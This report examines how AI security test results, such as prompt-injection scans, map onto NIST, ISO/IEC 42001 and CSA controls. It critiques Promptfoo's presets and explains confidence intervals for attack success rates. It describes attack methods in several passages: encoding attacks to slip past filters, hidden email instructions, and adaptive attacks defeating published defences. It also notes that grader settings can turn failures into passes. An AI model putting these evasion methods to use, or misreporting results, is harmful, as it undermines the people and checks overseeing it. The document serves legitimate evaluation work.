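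By this count, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 AICM controls. The count doesn't measure how much of ISO/IEC 42001 the AICM covers, because it leaves out any ISO requirement with no AICM counterpart. Yet Bregkou also recommends the AICM as guidance for companies that want an ISO certificate, and those companies need to know which ISO requirements the AICM covers.

The ISO row may also depend on other standards. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping*, a 2025 draft, compared the AICM with ISO/IEC 42001 "complemented by ISO 27001 and 27002", which cover general information security. If the new counts follow the same approach, that would explain why a standard for managing AI leaves only five full gaps in a catalogue that includes physical security and encryption keys. A company that holds only the 42001 certificate should check which standard closes each gap.

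A framework can have many full gaps without being weak on AI security. Bregkou attributes NIST's 110 full gaps largely to scope, since the AI RMF leaves matters such as data-centre security to other documents. AIUC-1 has 104, but the CSA rates its alignment as high because 97 of them concern general controls that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to ISO 27001 and SOC 2. One of the other seven is AIS-15, which Bregkou describes as prompt injection "as a positive control". AIUC-1 does require tests for prompt injection, so the CSA apparently distinguishes testing for an attack from having a measure against it.

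The CSA's most useful addition is the note that can accompany a partial gap. BSI's *CSA transition course CCM version 4.0* (2020) gives an example from the CSA's cloud catalogue. An older version of a control on audit policies lacked the words "apply and evaluate" and the requirement for a review at least once a year, and the note lists both omissions. A company can see from the note what it needs to add, which it could not learn from a strength score of 5 that showed only that something was missing.

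### Why mappings do not always chain

When no crosswalk exists between two documents, it is tempting to go through a third. Suppose that three controls call for the following:

- X calls for a test with hidden instructions (a), a record of the success rate (b) and a named person in charge of testing (c).
- Y calls for a named person in charge of testing (c) and a yearly policy review (d).
- Z calls for a yearly policy review (d) and staff training (e).

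So X = {a, b, c}, Y = {c, d} and Z = {d, e}. One crosswalk would correctly record that X intersects with Y, because both contain c, and another that Y intersects with Z, because both contain d. A seller that followed both would conclude that its evidence for X helps with Z, but X and Z share nothing, and a complete file on X contains nothing about policy reviews or training.

This example proves that "intersects with" does not chain, but in other cases the first and last controls do overlap. If Z were {c, e}, it would share c with X, yet both crosswalks would have the same labels as before. Someone therefore has to read X and Z to determine whether they overlap.

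"Subset of" does chain. If everything in X is in Y, and everything in Y is in Z, then everything in X must be in Z. The main combinations are:

| X to Y | Y to Z | What follows for X and Z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Any relation | X has the same relation to Z as Y does |
| Subset of | Subset of | X is a subset of Z |
| Superset of | Superset of | X is a superset of Z |
| Superset of | Subset of | X and Z share at least Y |
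| Intersects with | Subset of | X and Z overlap, by an unknown amount |
| Subset of | Intersects with | Nothing |
| Subset of | Superset of | Nothing |
| Intersects with | Intersects with | Nothing |

The combination of "subset of" and "superset of" matters most for a hub such as the SCF. Govern 2.1 in the AI RMF covers documented roles and lines of communication, while A.6.2.2 in ISO/IEC 42001 covers the requirements for an AI system. The SCF marks both as subsets of AAT-01, its broad control on AI governance, with a strength of 10. If the SCF's judgements are right, a company that meets all of AAT-01 would meet both. But a company that has only documented its roles has met a small part of AAT-01 and may have done nothing about system requirements.

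Even a match labeled "equal" can be wrong, because the label records an expert's opinion, not a mathematical fact. The SCF marks AAT-17, a control on preventing harm by tracking risks, as equal to both Measure 2.2, on evaluations with human subjects, and Measure 3.1, on tracking unanticipated risks. If both matches were strictly true, Measure 2.2 would equal Measure 3.1, and a company could show that it treats its test participants properly by producing a list of emerging risks. At least one of the matches must be looser than its label. A loose match may do little harm alone, but it makes every chain of mappings that uses it less accurate.

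Chains of mappings also mix rationales and purposes. Scarfone and colleagues warn mapping users not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. They also note that software cannot convert "intersects with" into a supportive relation, because the label doesn't identify what overlaps.

Some tools chain mappings anyway. STIG Viewer's *Business Process Definition* shows routes from an SCF control to a NIST catalogue through several published mappings. One route has four steps: equal, intersects, intersects, equal. The equal steps change nothing, so the route amounts to two overlaps in a row, as with X, Y and Z. STIG Viewer labels such routes "derived by us, not asserted by any source", but a compliance officer who copies the result into a spreadsheet could easily lose that label.

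### Collecting evidence once

Many compliance products are marketed as a way for a company to do its work once and use it for many frameworks. The SCF's publisher states that one SCF control can "simultaneously satisfy requirements" across dozens of laws and frameworks. This is true when the company meets the whole control and each requirement is equal to the control or a subset of it. The three SCF controls matched to A.6.2.4 only overlap with it, so a company that meets all three might still leave part of the ISO control uncovered.

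The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping* sells comparisons between pairs of frameworks for $299 each, including one between the CSA's cloud catalogue and ISO 27002. By the company's count, work done for the cloud catalogue provides evidence for 69 of 93 ISO controls (74.2%), while work done for ISO 27002 provides evidence for only 111 of 197 cloud controls (56.3%). A buyer who hears that two frameworks "overlap by 74%" should ask in which direction. The same page also gives 97% as the share of ISO controls with at least one candidate match before any review. The Art of Service explains the difference openly, but a less careful seller could advertise the 97%. All three figures describe the framework documents, which can't show whether a company's earlier work was any good.

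These products save work despite their flaws. Chin (2018), in *Methodology for the Mapping of the Cloud Controls Matrix*, explains that the CSA included mappings to reduce "compliance fatigue". Much of that fatigue comes from repeatedly asking the same engineers for the same records. A hub also saves work for those who make the mappings. Comparing 262 documents directly with each other would take 34,191 crosswalks, while comparing each with a hub takes 262. Few organisations could complete the direct comparisons, so without an imperfect hub there would often be no mapping at all.

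Reusing evidence across frameworks saves work as long as the company separates collecting the evidence from judging it. Suppose the seller of an AI assistant spends three weeks testing it and writing the report, then an hour comparing the report with each control. If the seller stores the report with its version, date and criterion for success, it doesn't have to repeat the three weeks of work for a second framework. A crosswalk can also shorten the search for relevant controls. Skipping the hour of comparison would save little more time, and the seller could miss that the report lacks a threshold or leaves out resilience.

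## A testing tool's built-in mappings: Promptfoo

Some testing tools map their own results to frameworks, including Promptfoo, a widely used open-source tool for testing AI applications. The seller enters a framework's name, and the tool runs a set of attacks and arranges the results under that framework's headings. Promptfoo's attacks can produce good evidence about a product, but its framework labels are much less reliable. As of July 2026, its documentation misdescribed eight of NIST's Measure outcomes, and many of the tests it assigned to an outcome measured something else.

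Webster and D'Angelo write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they founded the company in 2024, that more than 350,000 developers have used the tool, and that teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies rely on it. OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it would acquire the company, and a week later Promptfoo said that it had joined OpenAI.

### From a framework's name to a set of attacks

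Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* describes how a scan works. The seller names a target, such as the support assistant, and describes its purpose. Each plugin generates attacks for one kind of weakness. Strategies rework those attacks, for example by encoding them to get past a filter, or by rewriting a failed attack until it succeeds. A grader, normally another AI model, decides whether each attack worked.

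Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* counts 157 plugins. A preset is a name that stands for a list of them. If the seller enters the preset for Measure 2.7, Promptfoo runs three plugins. It generates five attacks per plugin by default, so the scan starts with 15 attacks before the strategies add variations. The preset for the whole Measure function combines 19 different plugins, so that scan starts with 95 attacks.

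Promptfoo covers 20 outcomes with those 19 plugins, so it uses some of them many times. It uses the plugin for excessive agency most often. This plugin checks whether a model takes too much initiative or misunderstands what it can do. Promptfoo's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* lists it among the tests for 13 of the 20 outcomes. Five attempts to make the assistant overstep its role could therefore supply evidence under 13 headings, and a reader who sees only the headings may think the seller ran 13 separate tests.

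Promptfoo includes every framework it supports in the report unless the user chooses particular ones. A seller that only wanted to find data leaks may receive results sorted under ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act without having read either.

### Promptfoo's wording beside NIST's

Promptfoo lists 21 of the Measure function's 22 outcomes. It omits Measure 1.3, which covers involving assessors who did not develop the system. The omission is unfortunate because developers often run Promptfoo on their own products.

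Eight of the 21 descriptions are about a different subject from NIST's text:

| Outcome | Promptfoo's description | Subject of NIST's text | Tests that Promptfoo assigns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 | Regular evaluation of safety risks | Monitoring in production | Excessive agency, misinformation |
| 2.6 | Potential for misuse and abuse | Demonstrating that the system is safe | Weapons, unsafe practices |
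| 2.8 | Privacy and data protection | Transparency and accountability | Access to other users' data and functions |
| 2.9 | Assessment of "risk values" | Explaining and validating the model | Excessive agency |
| 2.13 | Effectiveness of transparency methods | Whether the organisation's own tests and metrics work | Excessive agency |
| 4.1 | Feedback from users and stakeholders | Fitting measurement to the place of use, with expert advice | Excessive agency, misinformation |
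| 4.2 | Improvements or declines in performance | Expert input on whether the system performs as intended | Excessive agency, misinformation |
| 4.3 | Links between performance and business value | Improvements or declines, based on consultation and field data | Excessive agency, misinformation |

Some of these errors look like text placed in the wrong row. Promptfoo's description of 2.4 nearly matches the first sentence of NIST's 2.6, its description of 4.1 repeats the one it gives for 3.3, and its description of 4.2 is a shortened version of NIST's 4.3. Others are harder to explain. NIST does mention business value, but in Map 1.4.

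An error in the text can spread to other mappings. Promptfoo names 2.8 and 2.10 as the privacy outcomes that align with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but only 2.10 is about privacy. A company that followed the link from the GDPR to 2.8 would use privacy tests as evidence for NIST's outcome on transparency and accountability.

Several of the other descriptions are close to NIST's but omit demanding requirements. Promptfoo's description of Measure 1.1 omits the instruction to start with the most significant risks and to document what the organisation will not or cannot measure. Its description of Measure 2.5 omits the requirement to document how far results generalise. In Measure 2.1, Promptfoo replaces NIST's term TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) with "AAVV" (assessment, audit, verification and validation). This error is harmless unless someone copies it into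 a questionnaire, where it would suggest that the seller had not read the NIST document.

Promptfoo also drops the phrase "as identified in the map function" throughout, including from 2.7. That phrase links testing to the seller's own risk analysis, and without it a fixed list of attacks seems enough for any product. The seller can partly compensate by writing a detailed purpose, which Promptfoo uses to tailor the attacks, but the purpose does not change which plugins the preset contains.

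### Whether the tests fit the outcomes

Promptfoo accurately describes Measure 2.11 as an evaluation of fairness and bias, but tests it with attempts to obtain hate speech, harassment and insults. An assistant that politely refuses refunds more often to customers with foreign-sounding names would pass these tests. To find that problem, testers could send the same refund request under many different names and compare the decisions. Promptfoo's separate plugins for bias by age, disability, gender and race would be more relevant, but the preset for 2.11 doesn't include them.

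No attack is suitable for testing the impact outcomes, 4.1 to 4.3. NIST wants the organisation to consult experts and users about whether its measurements are any good. The evidence would be a record of those consultations and what changed as a result. Testing whether the assistant resists spreading misinformation doesn't show whether the consultations took place.

A saved Promptfoo configuration, with the attacks it generated, supplies much of the test documentation that NIST calls for under Measure 2.1. Yet Promptfoo's preset for 2.1 consists of attempts to extract personal information, and those attempts could all succeed without making the documentation any worse.

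For security, under 2.7, the preset contains three plugins. The first asks the target for help with cybercrime. This tests whether a user can misuse the assistant against somebody else, so it reveals little about whether an attacker can break into the assistant itself. The other two try to run operating-system commands (shell injection) and manipulate database queries (SQL injection) through the model. Both are real attacks on a product that can run commands or query a database. Promptfoo lists injection attacks as not applicable to a plain chatbot that can do neither. Such a chatbot would withstand ten of the 15 starting attacks because they would have nothing to attack.

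The support assistant's main danger is a hidden instruction in an incoming email, and none of the three plugins is designed to test for it. Promptfoo has a plugin for indirect prompt injection, which places instructions in material that the model reads, but the full NIST preset of 19 plugins does not include it. Promptfoo suggests adding a strategy of known jailbreak templates to the 2.7 tests, but notes elsewhere that those templates do not cover modern prompt injection techniques.

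A fuller security evaluation of the assistant could start with plugins that Promptfoo already offers:

- indirect prompt injection, with the attack in the body of an email
- data exfiltration, in which hidden instructions make an agent send sensitive data out
- the three access tests that the NIST preset assigns to 2.8, including one for reaching another customer's records
- order fraud, which covers abuse of refund policies
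- memory poisoning, if the assistant remembers earlier conversations

The access tests show the harm a wrong label can do. The seller's 200 attempts to obtain another customer's data are plainly security evidence, but Promptfoo's scheme would put them under 2.8. A seller that ran only the security preset would therefore miss them, and a seller that ran the 2.8 preset would file them under NIST's outcome on transparency.

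Even after running all of those plugins, the seller would need a penetration test of the ordinary software around the model and a check on the model's supplier. For the resilience half of 2.7, it would also need a timed drill for its staff.

### The ISO/IEC 42001 preset

Promptfoo's *ISO 42001* states that the standard covers "seven key risk domains": accountability and human oversight, fairness, privacy, robustness, security, safety, and transparency. These are sensible subjects for an AI policy, but the standard is organised into numbered clauses, with titles such as "AI risk treatment" in NIST's crosswalk, and nine areas of controls in Annex A. A seller therefore can't cite "the robustness domain" in a Statement of Applicability, and an auditor would have to ask which control the seller meant.

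The ISO preset combines 30 plugins, and some of them fit better than their NIST counterparts. The fairness heading includes the four bias plugins and hate speech. Besides shell and SQL injection, the security heading includes two more tests, one that tries to make the system fetch malicious resources and one that tries to reach debugging commands. The same assistant could therefore do well on fairness under Promptfoo's NIST heading and badly under its ISO heading. The difference would come from Promptfoo's choice of plugins, since neither NIST nor ISO specifies these tests.

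Other choices are odd. The tests for transparency include whether the model makes political statements or mishandles religious content, but an assistant could pass these without giving customers any sign that they are dealing with an AI system. For accountability and human oversight, Promptfoo includes a test for overreliance, which the ISO page describes as ensuring that users don't blindly trust the system's output. But Promptfoo also describes the same plugin as testing whether the *model* relies on a user's incorrect assumption. That is useful to know, but it isn't evidence of human oversight, which depends on what the seller's staff do with the assistant's decisions.

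Promptfoo's boldest claim is that running all seven domains of the preset provides "a comprehensive assessment of your AI management system's compliance with international standards". But sending prompts to the assistant can't test the policies, roles, procedures and reviews in that system. For example, the assistant has no information about whether the company carried out its last internal audit, so its answer to that question would be worthless as evidence. An assistant could resist every attack in the preset even if its maker had no AI policy, no risk assessment and nobody in charge of testing.

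Near the end of the same page, Promptfoo more reasonably suggests that regular testing can help a company demonstrate due diligence to auditors. A series of dated scans, compared with thresholds the seller set beforehand, would help an auditor examine the control on verification and validation. The auditor would still have to judge whether the seller chose suitable attacks and acted on the results.

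### Four kinds of fault

The problems in the two presets fall into four groups, and each needs a different repair.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong text | The tool misstates what the framework asks for | 2.8 described as privacy | Copy the wording from the framework |
| Wrong test | The attacks measure something other than the item | 2.11 tested with insults | Choose tests that measure the item |
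| Partial coverage | The attacks answer only part of the item | 2.7 tested with three plugins | Add tests and name the parts still missing |
| Wrong object | The tool attacks a system, but the item concerns an organisation | A scan presented as an assessment of a management system | Use records, interviews or an audit |

No test of 2.7 can include every attack, but the label should not hide what is missing. Promptfoo presents its full preset as "complete NIST AI RMF compliance testing across all measures", so a seller has little reason to suspect that it omits hidden instructions in email.

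A mapping is hardest to fix when its tests examine the wrong thing, because better attacks don't help. For example, Promptfoo could add more plugins for Measure 4.1, but their results still wouldn't provide any information about the company's consultations with experts.

Promptfoo's mapping for outcome 2.13 has three faults. It wrongly describes the outcome as the effectiveness of transparency methods, and then tests for excessive agency, which doesn't measure transparency. The real outcome concerns the organisation's testing, so an attack on the product tests the wrong thing.

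These faults do more damage when a tool uses its mappings to give pass or fail results. *AI Compliance & Risk Frameworks*, a user guide for another testing product, maps tests to NIST's outcomes in a table so similar to Promptfoo's that the two probably share an origin. Both tables omit 1.3 and assign excessive agency to the same 13 outcomes. The product marks each outcome "PASS" or "FAIL" and gives the framework an overall risk percentage. In the guide's sample report, Measure 2.1 fails. The guide describes 2.1 as "Privacy protections" and maps it to tests for leaks of personal data. A buyer who looked up 2.1 in NIST's text would conclude that the company had failed to document its test sets, and would miss the possible leak of customers' data.

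### What Promptfoo admits, and what its results can support

On its NIST page, Promptfoo does acknowledge that three outcomes need more than automated testing: 2.12 needs monitoring of infrastructure, 3.3 needs organisational procedures for feedback, and 4.3 needs business context. It also tells users to combine automated tests with manual review and to work on all four functions of the framework, not only Measure. This is good advice, but it contradicts the promise of complete testing on the same page. The list should also include Measures 1.3, 2.4 and 4.1, which depend on what an organisation does. Of the three it lists, Promptfoo assigns no test to 2.12 but still assigns attacks to 3.3 and 4.3.

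The tool is much more useful if the seller ignores the framework presets and starts from its own risks. Promptfoo lets users write a rule in plain language and then generates attempts to make the target break it. Two examples in its documentation closely fit the support assistant. One forbids disclosing another customer's order, ticket or profile data, and the other forbids refunds outside the published return window unless a manager has approved an exception.

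To make a proper result claim, a seller could raise the number of attempts for each rule from five to 50, run the scan, and report, "On this date, 2 of 50 attempts to obtain a forbidden refund from this version succeeded, according to the tool's grader." The seller can also tag each run with the exact version of its code, and the tag stays with the results when the seller shares them. After a repair, the seller can use Promptfoo's Retry strategy to add earlier failures to the next scan, which gives it a record of the retest.

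Promptfoo can use a custom script, so the seller could have the script send a real email to a test copy of the assistant and return the output for grading. That output should include the payment record as well as the assistant's written reply. Otherwise, the grader may miss a refund that the assistant paid without mentioning it.

Buyers should ask for the configuration file along with the results, because the seller controls much of what counts as a failure. In Promptfoo, a user's instructions to the grader override the default criteria when the two conflict, and a user can lower the severity of a whole category of findings. Both options have honest uses. For example, a bank may want its assistant to discuss investment funds by name, which a strict default might count as financial advice. But a seller could also use them to turn awkward failures into passes, and a buyer could not tell from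 the report's totals.

The file also shows which model generated and graded the attacks. Promptfoo says the choice of attacking model is extremely important, and that attacks generated locally are generally low quality with most models. Attacks are in English by default, although the documentation says many models have weaker protections in other languages. A low success rate can therefore result from either a well-defended product or weak attacks. Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* also says that success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts, the prompts and the judge.

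### HackerOne's mapped findings

HackerOne, a security company that organises testing by outside researchers, also maps test results to frameworks automatically, but it makes more modest claims about the mapping. In *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, Gautam explains that the company's reports cross-reference each accepted finding to frameworks, including NIST's, so that security and compliance teams do not have to match findings to controls by hand in spreadsheets. Gautam states that this mapping "does not constitute regulatory certification and does not guarantee compliance".

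HackerOne's approach is also safer because it maps weaknesses that testers have found. Suppose a tester obtains a refund with a hidden instruction, and the report links the finding to Measure 2.7. The compliance team can use the link to decide where the problem belongs in its NIST file, but the link doesn't imply that the seller has met 2.7. If the link is wrong, the team may file the finding in the wrong place, but the finding is still true.

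If a report is built from findings and none is linked to an outcome, the testers may have attacked that area thoroughly without success, or they may never have tried. A reader needs the scope of the test to tell which. HackerOne is also less careful in some of its marketing than in its disclaimer. Gautam writes that each finding now carries its "full compliance lineage", which a hurried manager could easily mistake for proof of compliance.

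Dreadnode, another maker of red-teaming software, shows more directly what was tested. Dreadnode's *Compliance* describes a progress bar for each framework that gives the percentage of its categories the operation tested. This gives at least a rough idea of how much went untested. The display is called "Compliance Coverage", but a full bar means only that testers tried something in every category. The bar would be full even if every attack had succeeded, so it supports an activity claim.

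### The tester's independence after the acquisition

OpenAI sells AI models and now owns Promptfoo, a tool that companies use to test them. It plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for building and running AI agents, with reports that help customers meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations". If the seller builds the support assistant on Frontier with an OpenAI model and keeps Promptfoo's default settings, OpenAI will have supplied the model, the platform, the testing tool, and the models that generate and grade the attacks.

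This gives OpenAI an interest in the results, because it might lose customers if the tool found many weaknesses in products built on its models. It also has a reason to keep the tests strict, since a customer who loses money to a simple attack may leave too. None of the published documents suggests that OpenAI has weakened the tests. A subtler risk arises if the target and the grader come from the same family of models. A trick that works on the target may also work on the grader, causing it to mark a successful attack as a failure.

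Webster and D'Angelo promise that Promptfoo will keep supporting models from many providers, and its code remains under the MIT licence, which lets anyone inspect, copy and change it. This safeguard is incomplete because, in the free edition, 11 of the 19 plugins in the NIST preset use Promptfoo's remote service, and the public code doesn't fully show how those attacks are generated. Users can switch the remote service off, but Promptfoo warns that this may lower the quality of the attacks.

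A seller can also use another company's model to generate the attacks and grade the results. Promptfoo recommends its default OpenAI provider, partly because some others, including Anthropic, may disable accounts that generate harmful test cases. An easier precaution is to keep the default attacks and have people or a different company's model regrade a sample of the results.

For most buyers, who ran the scan matters more than Promptfoo's change of owner. A seller that uses Promptfoo on its own assistant is doing a self-assessment, just as it was before the acquisition, so the scan would not satisfy the AICM's requirement for penetration testing by independent third parties. An outside tester using Promptfoo could satisfy it, provided the tester chose the plugins, wrote the grader's instructions and had no stake in the seller's or OpenAI's success.

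## What an attack success rate supports

A scan or red-team exercise usually produces a number such as "12 of 400 attacks succeeded", which the seller copies into questionnaires, NIST files and audit records. The number supports a result claim about one version of the assistant against attacks like those in the test. It is much weaker evidence about attackers who try many times or design new attacks for the product. A buyer can seldom compare it with another seller's number.

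### The range around 12 of 400

Twelve successes in 400 attempts is 3%, but a second run would probably give a different count because the model's output varies. If the assistant's long-run rate were exactly 3%, about 95% of such runs would produce between 6 and 19 successes. Srivastava and colleagues call the rate "session-specific" for this reason and suggest taking a rough figure from several runs.

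A confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small percentages. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.03 and n = 400, this gives about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the seller's risk tolerance is 1%, the whole interval lies above it, and the assistant fails. If the tolerance is 5%, the observed rate is within the limit, but the interval extends slightly above it, so the test hasn't ruled out an unacceptable rate. The seller should decide beforehand whether the observed rate or the upper end of the interval has to meet the limit. Running more attempts narrows the interval. With 60 successes in 2,000 attempts, the rate is still 3%, but the interval is about 2.3% to 3.8%.

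The same arithmetic applies to a series of reports, such as the rates of 9%, 5% and 3% in the ISO/IEC 42001 example. If each rate came from 400 attempts, the fall from 36 successes to 12 is far too large to be chance. The fall from 20 to 12 is less convincing, since a gap at least that big would occur about 15% of the time if the last repair had no effect.

If none of 200 attempts succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%, and any higher rate would make that result even less likely. When there are no successes, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the same bound. A rate of 1.5% would still mean about 150 leaks in 10,000 attempts. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

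Published results with zero successes have the same limit. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, an attacker might still be able to break up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

These intervals apply only to attacks like those sampled. The formulas treat the 400 attempts as a random draw from a larger pool, such as a stored collection of English emails. Another 10,000 attempts from the same collection would narrow the interval but would not make it more relevant to Spanish emails or new attack techniques.

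### When the judge makes mistakes

The count of 12 comes from an automated judge, which can err in two directions. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, give the relationship between the true rate and the rate a tester can expect to observe:

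observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Then 0.03 = 0.80t + 0.01(1 − t), where t is the true rate, so t = 0.02/0.79, or about 2.5%. That means about ten attacks really worked. The judge caught eight of them, missed two, and wrongly counted four failed attacks as successes. The corrected figure is close to the original only because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. If the judge's error rates are exactly right, the interval shifts to about 0.9% to 5.3%.

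Because failures greatly outnumber successes, a small change in specificity matters a lot. A judge with 97% specificity would, on average, mark 12 of 400 failed attacks as successful. If the seller estimated specificity by having people reread 100 failed attacks, and the judge had marked one of them successful, that result would fit a false-alarm rate between about 0.2% and 5.4%. The true attack success rate could then be between zero and about 3.5%, if the judge's sensitivity stays the same.

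For the assistant, a quicker remedy is to have someone reread all 12 attempts marked as successes, which would remove the false alarms in an hour or two. To look for missed successes, the reviewer can reread a sample of the other 388, as under NIST's Measure 2.13, and check the payment records for refunds. The judge found no leaks in the 200 data attempts, but if it overlooks a fifth of real leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate rises from 1.5% to about 1.9%.

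### Ten attempts instead of one

An attacker whose email fails can send another. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Replacing 3% with the lower and upper ends of the Wilson interval gives about 16% and 41%.

The 26% assumes that every attempt has the same odds of success, which is unlikely. Suppose the 400 attempts consisted of ten tries at each of 40 scenarios, such as a forwarded complaint or a fake invoice, and that four scenarios produced three successes each while the other 36 produced none. The average is still 3%. But if those counts reflect the real odds, ten tries at one of the four scenarios will succeed at least once about 97% of the time, and tries at the other 36 will always fail. For a scenario picked at random, the chance of at least one success in ten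 tries is 4/40 × 97%, or about 10%.

Uneven rates lower the figure because successes are concentrated in the weak scenarios. An attacker needs only one success, so further successes in a weak scenario add nothing, while tries at strong scenarios mostly fail. However, if the attacker can find out which scenarios are weak, the relevant figure is 97%.

Bunching also means that the 400 attempts in this example carry only about as much information as 114 independent attempts, which widens the interval around 3% to roughly 1% to 8%. Readers can see this if the report gives successes for each scenario, but not from the total of "12 of 400" alone.

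Published tests show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. VentureBeat reported figures for the next version, Opus 4.6, as an agent operating a graphical interface. The coding figures for Opus 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a developer's report on tests of a new model, published in September with Claude Fable 5.1. The last column of the table shows the results expected if every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success.

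| Model and setting | Rate per attempt | At least one success | If attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, strong injection attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 attempts | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong injection attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 attempts | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 attempts | Almost 100% |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.7% | 27 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts | Almost 100% |

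The last row is the closest to the support assistant's 3%. Only 2.68% of attempts worked, yet a persistent attacker broke two thirds of the scenarios. Anthropic also ran this test with extra checks that look for injected instructions in whatever the model reads. The success rate per attempt fell by about 85%, to 0.39%, but the number of broken scenarios fell by only about 59%, to 11. A seller that reports only the first reduction makes its checks look more effective against a persistent attacker than they are.

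Anthropic describes this test as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the target and risk detection each time they try. The support assistant's seller could make a similar argument if it watches for repeated suspicious emails and blocks the sender. Without such monitoring, the argument is weak, since anyone can email the assistant and easily try again.

The 26% figure also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. Suppose the first five emails each have a 3% chance of success, and the attacker then learns enough from the replies to write five more with a 30% chance each. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97⁵ × 0.7⁵, or about 86%. These numbers are invented, but experiments have found increases at least as large when attackers adapt.

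### Attacks designed for the target

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an evaluation of agent hijacking, which is prompt injection through data that an agent reads. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework that simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task for its user encounters data containing an attack. The attack counts as successful if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

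The agents ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting such attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then held a red-teaming exercise to develop attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back, so the attacks couldn't succeed merely by fitting the examples. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for.

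That model is more than two years old, so neither percentage describes current products. The gap between them still matters because a seller who had tested only with the existing attacks would have truthfully reported 11%, and a buyer could have mistaken that for the risk from an attacker who had studied the model.

CAISI also measured repeated attempts on five of the attacker's tasks. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every task had shared the 57% rate and the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The tasks also differed in how much harm they would do. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to steal and delete a user's largest files and demand a ransom. An average over such tasks is a poor guide to the likely damage. So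 is the count of 12 successful attacks on the assistant, which could be 12 improper refunds or 12 replies with an odd sentence in them.

Adaptive attacks can also defeat defences that developers add to a model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences. In the original tests, most had attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed set of attacks or a weak automated attacker. The new team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. Its attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences.

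The defences took different approaches, and the results were similar across them:

- Two relied on extra instructions or markings in the prompt. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%.
- One had trained the model to ignore injected instructions. Its rate went from 2% to 96%.
- Four were filters that tried to detect attacks. Three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth 71%.
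- One ran the model a second time with a hidden task and compared the results. Adaptive attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

The team also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants collectively beat every challenge. On a selected subset of scenarios, people succeeded in all of them while the automated search succeeded in 69%, so relying on the automated search alone would have missed weaknesses that people could find.

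These rates measure something different from the assistant's 3%. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with ample resources could break a defence, and they deliberately did not measure how hard it was. In one of their automated methods, the attacker ran 32 sessions of five rounds against each target. The rates therefore don't show that a typical email gets past these defences nine times in ten, and Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the results undermine any claim that a defence is strong because a fixed set of attacks failed.

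More recent models are also vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model, although some models were hijacked far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. This suggests that attacks that have succeeded against a robust model give a seller a harder test than a large collection that has succeeded only against weaker ones.

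### Comparing two success rates

An attack success rate of 3% does not by itself show that an assistant is twice as secure as a rival with a rate of 6%. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing such rates: the rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

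One published comparison of jailbreak methods reported a success rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one, but the two had different numbers of tries. The new method counted as successful on a request if the best of 392 responses passed, while the older one had a single response to each request. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. The number of tries alone could therefore account for much of the gap, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better.

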